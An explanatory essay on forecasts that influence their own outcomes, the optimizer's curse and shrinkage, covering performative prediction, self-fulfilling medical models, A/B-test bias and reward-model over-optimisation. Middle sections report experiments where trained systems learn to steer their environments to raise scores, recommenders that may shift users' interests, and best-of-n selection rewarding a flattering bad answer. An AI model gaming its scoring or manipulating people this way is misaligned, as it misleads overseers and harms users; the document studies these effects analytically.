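In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show that the problem in the bank example also arises elsewhere. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where only one report is self-consistent but another report scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring report is almost never self-consistent unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

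They also simulated 948 random problems with five possible outcomes and a forecaster rewarded according to a version of the Brier score. The average distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities was 0.10. With two outcomes, that distance would mean an error of about seven percentage points. These were toy problems, so the figure is only a rough guide to how large errors might be elsewhere.

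When there are two possible outcomes and the forecaster's influence is limited, a suitable scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes. But such a rule has to reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, some error remains under any proper scoring rule, and when the influence is small, the error grows at least in proportion to it.

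Perdomo and colleagues name the two kinds of good forecast. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest average loss when each model is scored on the outcomes it produces itself. It is performatively stable if no other model would better fit the outcomes it has produced. For the bank, forecasts of 0% and 100% are optimal and a forecast of 50% is stable.

Ordinary retraining tends to lead to the stable forecast. Suppose the newspaper starts by publishing 90% for every bank of this kind and finds that 82% of them fail. It then publishes 82%, finds that 75.6% fail, and so on. Each round moves the forecast a fifth of the remaining distance to 50%, so after ten rounds it is 54%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges like this if the loss function is smooth and curves steeply enough, and if small changes to the model have only small effects on outcomes. Without those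 conditions, retraining may never settle. They also give conditions under which stable and optimal models must be close together. In the bank examples, the gap is 50 points when the forecast strongly influences the outcome and about 8 points when its influence is weak.

When there are several self-consistent reports, the one that retraining reaches depends on where it starts, not on which is best. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank run for which published forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove correct. With their formula, a newspaper that starts at 50% and keeps correcting itself ends at 10%, while one that starts at 70% ends at 90%. They see some safety in this because the procedure isn't aimed at a particular outcome, though it can still end at a forecast that makes a run likely.

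Dividing influence among many people also helps. In a prediction market where each trader has little influence, the price ends up close to a self-consistent forecast because no trader can gain much by trying to change the outcome.

### Forecasting each response separately

Sometimes no single forecast can be correct. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above one-half. Distancing always prevents an outbreak in this example, and an outbreak always occurs without it, so any forecast above one-half leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many. Retraining the model would make its forecast alternate between 0% and 100% forever.

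The solution is to give a conditional forecast for each response, predicting many cases without distancing and few with it. Both forecasts stay true whatever the policymakers do. Climate scientists do something similar when they forecast temperatures under several scenarios for future pollution.

A conditional forecast works only if it affects the outcome solely through the responses it lists. If an alarming forecast frightens people into staying at home, there may be few cases even without official distancing, and the conditional forecast will be wrong. Boeken and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed only if the listed responses block every route from forecast to outcome. They mention that some Covid-19 forecasters instead looked only a few days ahead, so that new policies would have little time to affect the outcome.

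Conditional forecasts make it possible to be correct again, but they don't restore the incentive to be correct, because ordinary scoring rules still reward the forecaster for steering the choice of response. Hudson's competing forecasters are meant to solve this problem, and Boeken and colleagues offer two other remedies.

One approach is to pay the forecaster mainly for how well things turn out and add a small bonus for accuracy. Suppose the flood agency pays £1 for every £1,000 of value and knows that its best programme is worth at least £5 million more than any other. Recommending the wrong programme would cost the forecaster at least £5,000, so an accuracy bonus of less than £5,000 would never make a wrong recommendation worthwhile. The bonus gives the forecaster a reason to report the full range of results accurately, which payment for value alone does not. But the agency has to know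 the size of the gap before it hears the forecasts.

The other remedy is to charge the forecaster only for error, leaving out the part of the Brier loss that comes from uncertainty. If n similar banks receive the same forecast p and a share r of them fail, the newspaper can charge the forecaster

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

On average this penalty equals (p − f(p))², which measures only the forecast's error. A report of 50% then has an average penalty of zero and a report of 0% has an average penalty of 0.01, so the correct report scores better. The method needs at least two outcomes for each forecast, so it doesn't work for an event that happens only once.

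### When a trained system steers

Training a machine-learning system on a fixed set of past outcomes does not reward it for influencing outcomes, because training adjusts its predictions to match records that the predictions cannot change. The system would learn to steer outcomes through its predictions only if some process rewarded those predictions for their effects.

Selection can favor forecasters whose predictions influence events in ways that raise their scores, as when an agency keeps renewing its best-scoring consultants' contracts. Hudson lists other ways this behavior can arise. A system may search through possible predictions and choose the one with the best expected score. A system trained only on historical data may also behave differently once it can influence events, if it learned in training to do whatever earns a high score.

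In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested how selection affects machine-learning systems. They call an incentive hidden if it exists but the training method does not teach the system to follow it. They worry that a developer could change the training method for an unrelated reason and expose a hidden incentive.

In one test, a system repeatedly guessed two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best guess for both was zero. But if the system guessed more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became easier to guess in the next round. In another test, a system played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more in the current round but lowered the next round's score by one point. Krueger and colleagues set the training to count only the current round, so the system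 was supposed to defect.

With ordinary training, systems almost always behaved as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which several systems learn side by side and, at intervals, copies of the best fifth replace the worst fifth. Many systems then gave up accuracy or points in the current round to make the next one easier. Failures were more common with large populations and frequent replacement. The scoring had not changed, but systems that had made their own environments easier had better scores at replacement time, so they were more likely to be copied.

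Some systems failed even when replacement happened after every round, so looking further ahead was not the only cause. Krueger and colleagues suspect that the selection was responding to a correlation between past and present behavior. A system that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, and so is probably receiving the benefit. To check, they ran Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, with no population and no weight on future rewards. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

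The proposed remedy was to move each system to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that another system got the benefit of any steering. In both tests, this reduced steering to nearly the level seen with ordinary training, although with small populations and constant replacement the systems still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

These experiments show that a system can steer without anyone intending it and without the system planning to. Krueger and colleagues deliberately made the tests simple enough that a system would find the incentive if its training exposed it, so the results don't show how often a large model would find a similar incentive in a complicated environment.

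### Recommender systems

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that systems which choose online content to maximise clicks learn to make their users more predictable. A system can get more clicks by learning what people like, or by changing people until they like what it can easily supply. Russell suggests that people with extreme political views may be easier to predict, so a system built only to maximise clicks could push users towards extremes.

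Krueger and colleagues describe two ways this might work. A recommender could change people's interests, or it could drive away the people whose clicks are hard to predict. They cite some evidence for the first step of each: an experiment in which seeing a fake news story made people more likely to think it accurate, and research on how inflammatory outlets may attract readers with extreme views while putting off moderate ones.

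A small simulation included both effects. At each step a user arrived, the recommender put one type of article at the top of the page, and the user clicked on something. Users always became more interested in the type of article shown at the top, and they became more or less likely to return depending on how much that article interested them. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

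Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner. It also changed the audience faster, and changed people's interests faster and by more in total. At equal accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training only above 60%, which suggests that a recommender has to be fairly good before it can exploit its influence. Moving recommenders between groups of users had worked in the simpler tests but did not work well here.

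The simulation supports part of Russell's argument. If recommendations change people, then selecting recommenders for accuracy can increase the change. Krueger and colleagues assumed that recommendations change people, so the simulation can't show that they do. Interests and audiences also drifted under ordinary training, so finding such drift on a real platform would not prove that the system had learned to cause it.

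Evidence from real platforms is less favourable to the claim, though it is indirect. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 on an experiment with Facebook and Instagram users around the 2020 US election. For three months, a randomly chosen group saw posts in chronological order instead of the order picked by the platform's algorithm. They spent less time on the platforms, but their political polarisation did not change detectably. This is evidence against large, rapid effects on political attitudes. But the experiment did not measure how predictable people's clicks became, and three months may be too short to reverse the effects of years of use. Russell's mechanism is plausible, but there is no proof that it has made real users much more predictable.

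### The dark room

Some theories of the brain seem to imply that every animal is a forecaster that influences the outcomes it predicts. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle holds, roughly, that living things act to keep surprise low, where the surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability. Critics ask why, in that case, animals don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. A 2026 review, *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, recounts that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has repeated this objection.

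Friston replies that surprise depends on what the animal expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes how variable an animal's experiences are from how improbable they are under the animal's model of the world. Evolution and learning have given animals models in which they are usually fed, warm and hydrated. Suppose an animal's model gives a 99% probability to being fed at any moment and 1% to being hungry. Each moment of hunger then has a surprise of 4.6, and each moment of being fed 0.01. A dark room without food would therefore keep surprising this animal, even though nothing in the room changes. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might be quite content there.

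A second reply, from *Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020), is that an agent that minimises its errors over the long run will explore, because what it learns now will prevent errors later.

The first reply answers the objection by treating the animal's needs as predictions. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark describe goals as predictions that the brain holds with great confidence, some innate and others acquired from habit or from other people. They accept that the order of priority can vary, as when a hunger striker puts another goal above eating. But if predictions can include any goal, we can't infer much about what an animal will do from the fact that it minimises surprise unless we also know what it expects.

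The reply also doesn't help with a paid forecaster. The Brier score includes no expectation that the bank will survive or that people will be fed, so a forecaster who cares only about that score would prefer the dark room.

### Accurate models that harm patients

Doctors often use a model's predictions to decide whom to treat, and then judge the model by how accurate those predictions were. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can go wrong, using the example of a hypothetical cancer centre. The centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and keeps the treatment only for patients with the best predicted survival, who are those with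 slow-growing tumours. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the centre withdraws it from the patients who benefit most from it.

The following figures are invented to show the effect. Suppose the two groups are the same size.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with slow-growing tumours | 70% (treated) | 70% (treated) |
| Survival with fast-growing tumours | 40% (treated) | 20% (untreated) |
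| Average survival | 55% | 45% |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

AUC, a standard measure of how well a model separates patients, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. It rises here because the patients with poor predictions now do even worse. Someone looking only at the AUC would conclude the model had improved.

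Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when this happens in a simple setting. Patients fall into two groups, doctors used to treat either everyone or no one, the model leads them to treat only one group, and the mix of patients stays the same. If treatment never reduces the chance of the predicted outcome in either group, the AUC will stay the same or rise. The model does harm if it takes treatment away from a group that benefits or gives it to a group it harms. If the AUC changes, the direction of the change shows whether the model helped, but only to someone who knows whether doctors used to treat everyone or no one.

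| Who gets treatment under the model | Earlier policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the best predicted survival | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with the best predicted survival | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with the highest predicted risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with the highest predicted risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

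If doctors give a new drug to the patients a model ranks at highest risk of a heart attack and the drug works, those patients will have fewer heart attacks and the model will separate them less well from everyone else. A hospital could then withdraw a good model because its accuracy had fallen. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that using a harmful model could raise its AUC, a measure of this separation, by more than 0.1.

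Checking calibration would expose the cancer centre's mistake, at least at first, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference to outcomes, because for each group either the treatment stayed the same or it had no effect. A useful model should therefore lose some calibration when doctors begin to act on it.

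Retraining would remove the warning. The updated model would predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, the centre would keep withholding treatment, and 20% would survive. The model would then be calibrated and performatively stable, but using it would still cause avoidable deaths. As *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains, stability means only that the data a predictor produces cannot refute it.

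The same process can hide medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. If the technology improved enough to save some of them, the hospital would not find out, because it would not be giving them ECMO. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions have influenced. This would weaken the feedback loop but leave the model with less to learn from, especially about the patients doctors no longer treat.

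Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing a model by its effect on patients. A hospital system could give the model to randomly chosen doctors and compare their patients' survival with that of other doctors' patients. The researchers also advise developers to predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment. At the cancer centre, such a model would have predicted 40% survival with radiotherapy and 20% without it for fast-growing tumours, and 70% either way for slow-growing ones.

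## Comparing options whose forecasts differ in reliability

Suppose the flood agency asks about the right outcome, pays for honest answers and gets forecasts of what each programme would cause. The forecasts will still contain error because they come from limited data. The barrier's 4% failure rate comes from only 50 barriers, so a little luck could explain why it is lower than the wetland's 6%. An agency that always picks the lowest figure will tend to pick figures that are too low.

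### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) gave this tendency its name in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest case, three options all have a true value of zero. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, and its error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. But the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option and believes its estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The average disappointment is 0.56 with two options, 1.54 with ten and about 2 with thirty.

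The general proof is short. Let *a* be the option with the highest estimate and *b* the option that is really best. Then F(a) is at least F(b), and V(a) is at most V(b), so

F(a) − V(a) ≥ F(b) − V(b).

The right-hand side averages zero because the estimate for *b* is unbiased, so the left-hand side, the disappointment, averages zero or more. It averages more than zero if another option sometimes gets a higher estimate than *b*. This holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve.

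The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ, because the best option then usually has the best forecast. The table shows the results for three options with evenly spaced true values.

| Gap between one option and the next | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | all equally good |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
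| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007), which fixed a mistake in their original simulation. The 2006 paper gave a disappointment of only 0.22 for a gap of 1.

Errors that every estimate shares also cause disappointment, but they don't add to the curse, which comes from the part of the error that differs between options.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) applies the idea to everyday life, where it may explain why the checkout lane we choose turns out to be slow and why a second date is less exciting than the first. In auctions, the closely related "winner's curse" is that the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and overpay. People who run online experiments often call the optimizer's curse the "winner's curse" too.

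### A perfect record by luck

The same thing happens with probabilities. Suppose the agency tests 20 designs of floodgate, each of which really fails 10% of the time, and tries each design 20 times. A given design has a 0.9²⁰, or 12%, chance of showing no failures. The chance that at least one of the 20 designs shows none is

1 − (1 − 0.9²⁰)²⁰ ≈ 92.5%.

The agency will usually find a gate with a perfect record, forecast a failure rate of zero, and get 10%.

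So far the agency has only been disappointed, because all the gates are equally good. Now suppose there is also a twenty-first design that fails only 5% of the time, and that the agency has tried it 1,000 times. That gate will show about 50 failures. An agency that picks the lowest observed failure rate will therefore reject the best gate at least 92% of the time, because after so many trials that gate has practically no chance of a perfect record by luck.

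### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which describes what the chooser would expect of such an option before seeing its estimate. Suppose that true values follow a bell curve with average m and standard deviation τ, and that an estimate's error has standard deviation σ. The best guess at the option's true value, called the posterior mean, is then

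posterior mean = m + r(estimate − m), where r = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Estimates vary partly because options differ, which contributes τ² to their variance, and partly because of error, which contributes σ². The fraction r is the share of this variance that comes from real differences. If r is 0.8, then on average 80% of an estimate's distance from the prior average is real and the rest is error. Moving the estimate towards that average to account for the error is called shrinkage.

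For failure rates, a common version of the formula has r = n/(n + k), where n is the number of trials and k is the weight given to the prior, measured in trials. Suppose flood programmes fail 8% of the time on average, and the agency gives this average the weight of 100 trials. The barrier has 50 trials, so r is one-third and its forecast failure rate rises from 4% to 6.7%. The wetland has 5,000 trials, so r is 0.98 and its forecast stays at about 6.0%, which is now lower than the barrier's.

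If the prior is correct, shrinkage removes the expected disappointment. Options with a posterior mean of 3 have true values that average 3, regardless of the other options' estimates, so this still holds for an option chosen because its posterior mean is the highest.

When every estimate is equally reliable and every option has the same prior, shrinkage lowers expectations but doesn't change the ranking. The statistician Andrew Gelman has this kind of case in mind in his blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), which shares Smith and Winkler's title. He considers a long series of choices between two options and writes that the problem is excessive optimism about what the decisions will achieve, rather than bad decisions. If an agency plans for 100 valleys, each with two equally good programmes, and the errors have a standard deviation of £1 million, it will overstate its total benefits by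 about £56 million even though none of its choices is bad. When reliability varies, as with the floodgates, choosing the option with the best forecast can also lead to bad decisions.

Correcting forecasts for average optimism is no substitute for shrinkage. In *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) give an example with two groups of ten options. The first group's true values vary a lot, and its estimates have little random error but are 2 too high on average. The second group's true values vary little, and its estimates are very noisy but have almost no bias. Subtracting the bias from every estimate lowers the average true value of the chosen option by about 0.40, because options from the second group with large overestimates are then chosen more often.

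Shrinkage also can't make up for results that were selectively left out. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) contrast two cases. If a company tests many different changes and launches the ones that do well, shrinkage with the right prior is enough. If it tests one change repeatedly and counts only the tests in which the change succeeded, it also has to correct for the missing failures.

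### How the bias changes direction

Suppose two groups of options are the same size, and the true values in each average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5 in the reliable group and 2 in the noisy group. If the chooser takes every option with a raw estimate above 1.5, 25% of the noisy options qualify but only 9% of the reliable ones, so about 74% of the picks are noisy. The noisy picks have an average estimate of 2.8 but an average true value of 0.6.

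Shrinkage multiplies each raw estimate by r, which is 0.8 for the reliable group and 0.2 for the noisy one. A reliable option therefore needs a raw estimate above 1.25 to get a shrunken estimate above 1, while a noisy option needs a raw estimate above 5. If the chooser takes every option with a shrunken estimate above 1, about 91% of the picks are reliable.

| Rule | Share of picks from the reliable group | Average true value of picks |
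|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate above 1.5 | 26% | 0.84 |
| Best 17% of each group | 50% | 1.00 |
| Shrunken estimate above 0.6 | 74% | 1.05 |
| Shrunken estimate above 1 | 91% | 1.42 |

The first three rules pick the same number of options, about 17% of the total, so their averages are directly comparable. The last rule picks about 7%.

Choosing by raw estimates therefore favours the options the chooser knows least about. Refunds in a decision market have the same effect when they raise prices. If the estimates are shrunk before they are compared, the choice instead favours the options that are easiest to predict.

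Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, study this problem in hiring and college admissions. An employer may judge one group of candidates less precisely than another, perhaps because it has less experience with them. Assuming that true quality follows the same bell curve in both groups, Emelianov and colleagues prove that taking the same share of each group gives a higher average quality than ranking all candidates by raw estimates. The second row of the table is an example. The quota improves quality, rather than trading it for fairness as quotas are usually thought to do, because it limits how many candidates the employer takes from the less precisely judged group on the strength of estimates that are too high by chance.

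A later version of the work, *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2021), adds employers who know how reliable their estimates are and shrink them correctly. These employers select too few people from the noisy group instead of too many. A quota can only lower the average quality of their picks, although Emelianov and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. (In the table, average quality falls by 0.05 from the third row to the second.) Both the over-selection and the under-selection reverse when the employer takes more than half of all candidates, because the worst-looking raw estimates also come from the noisy group.

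The second pattern is an old explanation for unequal pay. In 1972 the economist Edmund Phelps imagined employers who pay all workers their expected productivity but measure ability less precisely for workers of one race. Among workers with high test scores, those of that race earn less, even though both groups have the same average ability.

### The value of finding out

Choosing the option with the highest shrunken estimate is the right rule for a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average result, when they have one choice to make and can't learn more first. If the prior is correct, the shrunken estimate is the option's expected value, so favouring reliable options in this situation is not a mistake.

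But a chooser who follows this rule still passes over good options that are hard to predict. An option with a true value of 2 is among the best 2–3% of either group. It has a 93% chance of getting a shrunken estimate above 1 if it belongs to the reliable group, but only a 7% chance if it belongs to the noisy group. The chooser can't tell a good option in the noisy group from a mediocre one whose forecast was too high by chance, so the remedy is to find out more.

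The value of information is how much learning something before a choice raises the expected value of the choice. Suppose the two leading options are a reliable one with a shrunken estimate of 1.0 and a noisy one with a shrunken estimate of 0.9. Someone who has to choose now should take the reliable one and expect 1.0. But the noisy option's true value is still uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.89. If a study could reveal that value V, the chooser would switch whenever V turned out to be above 1.0, and could expect

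E[max(1.0, V)] ≈ 1.31.

The study is therefore worth up to 0.31. A study that revealed the true value of the reliable option would be worth only 0.13, because there is less left to learn about that option.

This advantage depends on how informative the study is. If each option could have only one more test, with the same error as before, the test would be worth 0.10 for the noisy option and 0.08 for the reliable one. An option that is hard to predict may also be hard to investigate. Investigating is more worthwhile if the result will guide many later choices. A flood agency responsible for 100 valleys could apply what it learns about wetlands many times, whereas an agency with one valley would have to recover the whole cost of the study there.

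Shortlists work in a similar way. Suppose an employer can interview people before hiring, and will hire only someone whose true quality is above 2. The candidate with the noisy forecast, whose shrunken estimate is 0.9, has an 11% chance of being that good, compared with 1.3% for the candidate with the reliable forecast, whose estimate is 1.0. The employer should interview the candidate with the noisy forecast first, although it should hire the other one if it can't hold interviews.

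Emelianov and colleagues also analyse two-stage selection, in which the employer learns each shortlisted candidate's true quality. Compared with shortlisting on raw estimates, shortlisting the same share of each group still helps if the shortlist is very long or barely longer than the number of places, but it can do some harm at lengths in between. This is probably because shortlisting many candidates with noisy estimates does less harm when the employer can discard the bad ones later.

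One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post, recommended spending most of the research effort on checking whether the options that look best really are that good, then counting any remaining uncertainty against an option in the final choice. The first recommendation follows from the value of information. The second goes further than shrinkage, because ranking options by cautious, lower estimates penalises uncertainty even after the estimates have been corrected for luck.

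### Disappointment in practice

Large projects often disappoint the people who choose them. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö cite research finding that companies overstate the revenue from about 80% of their capital projects. The usual explanations are optimism and deliberate exaggeration, but projects chosen for their high forecasts would also disappoint if the forecasts were unbiased.

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö tried to measure how much each explanation contributes, using 5,610 highway contracts that California's transport department awarded between 2000 and 2014. Each project attracted 5.8 bids on average, and the lowest bid won 86% of the time. The winning bids totaled $24.88 billion, but the department paid $27.65 billion, an overrun of $2.77 billion, or 11%.

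To separate the causes, the researchers looked at the 131 projects with only one bid, so the department had no bids to choose between. From these, they concluded that bids in general needed raising by about 2.7%. They then used the other projects to estimate how much costs really differed between contractors.

| Source of the overrun | Amount | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting low bids | $1.85 billion | 67% | 49–82% |
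| Bids too low in general | $0.67 billion | 24% | 0–45% |
| Unexplained | $0.25 billion | 9% | 3–20% |

This is good evidence that selection contributed a lot, but the exact shares depend heavily on those 131 projects. A contractor who expects no rivals may price a job differently, and contractors can bid low on purpose if they expect to recover the money when the plans change.

A department that shrank each winning bid towards its own engineers' estimate of the cost would have reduced the overrun from $2.77 billion to $0.63 billion. Its budgets would have been more accurate, but this would not have made the roads cheaper, because the formula shrinks every bid on a project by the same proportion and the lowest bid would still have looked cheapest.

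Online companies have more data because they run many A/B tests, which show different versions of a page or product to randomly chosen users. Kessler, in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, added up the measured benefits of changes that passed Amazon's tests in 2023. Shrinkage reduced the total by nearly 60%. It also changed which teams seemed to have contributed most, roughly halving one product group's share and raising another's by about 40%. A company that gave teams resources according to the raw totals would therefore misallocate some of them. But Kessler's lower figure is also an estimate that depends on the prior, so it doesn't show how the changes really performed.

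*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) points out that adding up the estimated effects of past winners can give a biased total even with an infinite number of experiments. The errors among winners are mostly in the same direction, so they don't cancel out over many experiments the way ordinary errors do.

Repeating the experiments gives a more direct test. Mudd and colleagues used 167 experiments that Meta had run a second time on new samples. Shrinking the first results towards zero reduced their average distance from the second results by 12%, and a more flexible method reduced it by 21%. The second results also contained errors, so no method could have reduced the distance to zero.

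In *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) tested four popular design ideas, including rounded buttons and faster pages, in eight experiments with a median of 2.4 million users. All eight effects were substantially smaller than previously reported. Two were statistically significant in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction. The researchers accept that some of the ideas may work better in other conditions, but think many of the earlier claims came from experiments too small to have even a 50% chance of detecting the real effect. In experiments that small, the effect is usually overstated when the result is significant. Even 2.4 million users were too few to measure effects on revenue or purchases, so the researchers had to use measures such as clicks.

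### Where the prior comes from

Shrinkage requires an average and a spread for the true values, and the chooser may have to guess both. One reader of the LessWrong post objected that the adjustment only produces new estimates, which might have the same problem. The objection is partly right, because if the assumed average or spread is wrong, the chosen option can still disappoint or turn out better than expected, and the ranking may be wrong.

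But taking estimates at face value relies on a prior too. The formula leaves an estimate unchanged only if its error is zero or τ is infinite. An infinite τ would mean that the chooser considered enormous true values as plausible as ordinary ones, which people who have run thousands of A/B tests know is false. *Power Analysis Is Essential* (Kohavi and colleagues, 2026) reports that effects are typically under 1% and rarely more than 2% or 3%. Suppose a small test measures a gain of 10%, with an error of 4 percentage points. If true effects average zero and have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the best guess is a gain of 0.6%. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the best guess is 2%. These answers differ, but both are far closer than 10% to the effects usually seen.

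The chooser can often estimate the prior from the results for all the options. Gelman notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and his own 2007 paper with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method treats the options' true values as draws from a common distribution and uses all the results to estimate that distribution's average and spread. He recommended a similar approach for Airbnb's experiments in *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”*.

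In an example from the comments on the LessWrong post, ten boxes contain gold coins, and each has a label estimating how many. The first box is labelled 50, which is exact. For each of the other nine, somebody rolled two 20-sided dice and added the difference to the true number, which gave labels of 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Someone who trusts the labels will choose the box labelled 60.

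The nine noisy labels average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5. The dice alone produce a variance of 66.5, which leaves 5 for real differences between the boxes. So r is 5/71.5, or 0.07, and the label of 60 shrinks to an estimate of 49.4. The exact box, with 50 coins, is now the better choice, and the other nine boxes each held 45.

The method led to the right choice, but only narrowly. Nine labels are too few to estimate a variance well. If the variance of the real differences, as estimated from the labels, had been 40, the 60 would have shrunk only to about 53, and the chooser would have taken the wrong box. A prior learned from data is most useful when there are many comparable options.

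The shape of the prior also matters. Extreme values are very rare under a bell curve, so if a few options really are exceptional, the formula will shrink their estimates too much. Mudd and colleagues found that uniform shrinkage pulled the strongest results in Meta's experiments down too far. In their simulations, it could do worse than no shrinkage when extreme values were common enough. Their more flexible method shrinks extreme results proportionally less. Suppose the prior average is 0 and both τ and σ are 1. Uniform shrinkage halves every estimate, turning 1 into 0.5 and 10 into 5. The flexible method turns 1 into 0.33 and 10 into 9.6. An estimate of 10 would be almost impossible if the prior were right, so it is more reasonable to doubt the prior than to attribute half of the estimate to luck.

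In Kessler's simulations, shrinkage with an inaccurate prior still gave a less biased total than the raw results, unless the company had assumed less than half the true spread. That is a fairly wide margin of error for a company with thousands of past tests, but a charity judging an unprecedented project may not be able to guess the spread that closely.

The flood agency is in between, since it knows a little about other flood programmes. With the prior worth 100 trials, the ranking changes when the agency thinks such programmes fail about 7% of the time on average. If it thinks the average is 8%, shrinkage makes the wetland look safer, but at 6% the barrier's forecast becomes 5.3% and the barrier still looks safer. Records of other kinds of flood programme could therefore help the agency choose, even though it isn't considering building any of them.

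## Optimising against a learned predictor in machine learning

A company that wants a language model to give better answers can't ask people to judge every answer the model might produce. It can instead train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer, and then search for answers with high predicted ratings. Over-optimisation happens when this search goes too far, so that the predicted ratings keep rising while the answers get worse.

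The parts of this process correspond closely to those of the agency's decision.

| Flood agency | Language model |
|---|---|
| Option: barrier or wetland | One possible output |
| Forecaster | Reward model |
| Forecast for each programme | Predicted rating for each output |
| True value of the programme | How good the output really is |
| Choose the best forecast | Select highly rated outputs, or train the model to produce them |

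A reward model learns from comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer, and developers adjust the reward model until its ratings predict those choices. The usual formula for the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two ratings. A lead of one point means a 73% chance and a lead of two points means 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding five points to every rating would change neither the predictions nor the choice. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a constant error like this to show that an inaccurate proxy need not do any harm. The harm depends on how the errors are related to the outputs that the search favours.

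The correspondence is imperfect. The agency has two options, whereas a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments could write about 10⁴⁷⁰ different answers of 100 fragments each. Wetlands also don't change in response to a forecaster's errors, but training moves a language model towards whatever answers get high ratings, including those rated highly by mistake.

The remaining difference makes machine learning safer. Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons that people have already made, so its training doesn't reward it for steering the choice, unlike the training in Hudson's experiments.

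### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to search is best-of-n sampling. The language model generates n answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring answer, with no change to either model.

A small example, adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a language model gives a good answer to a prompt 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. The answers have true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. The reward model rates each answer at 60% of its true quality, but mistakenly adds 0.4 for a feature that only the bad answer has, such as a flattering opening. The ratings are then 0.54 for the good answer, 0.36 for the mediocre one and 0.64 for the bad one.

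| Answers sampled (n) | Chance of selecting the bad answer | Average rating | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 64% | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 98% | 0.64 | 0.41 |

Before any selection, this reward model's ratings have a correlation of 0.82 with true quality, because it correctly ranks the two common answers and the bad one hardly ever appears. Choosing the highest-rated of four answers improves quality. With 50 answers, however, the bad one probably appears at least once, and it gets the highest rating whenever it appears.

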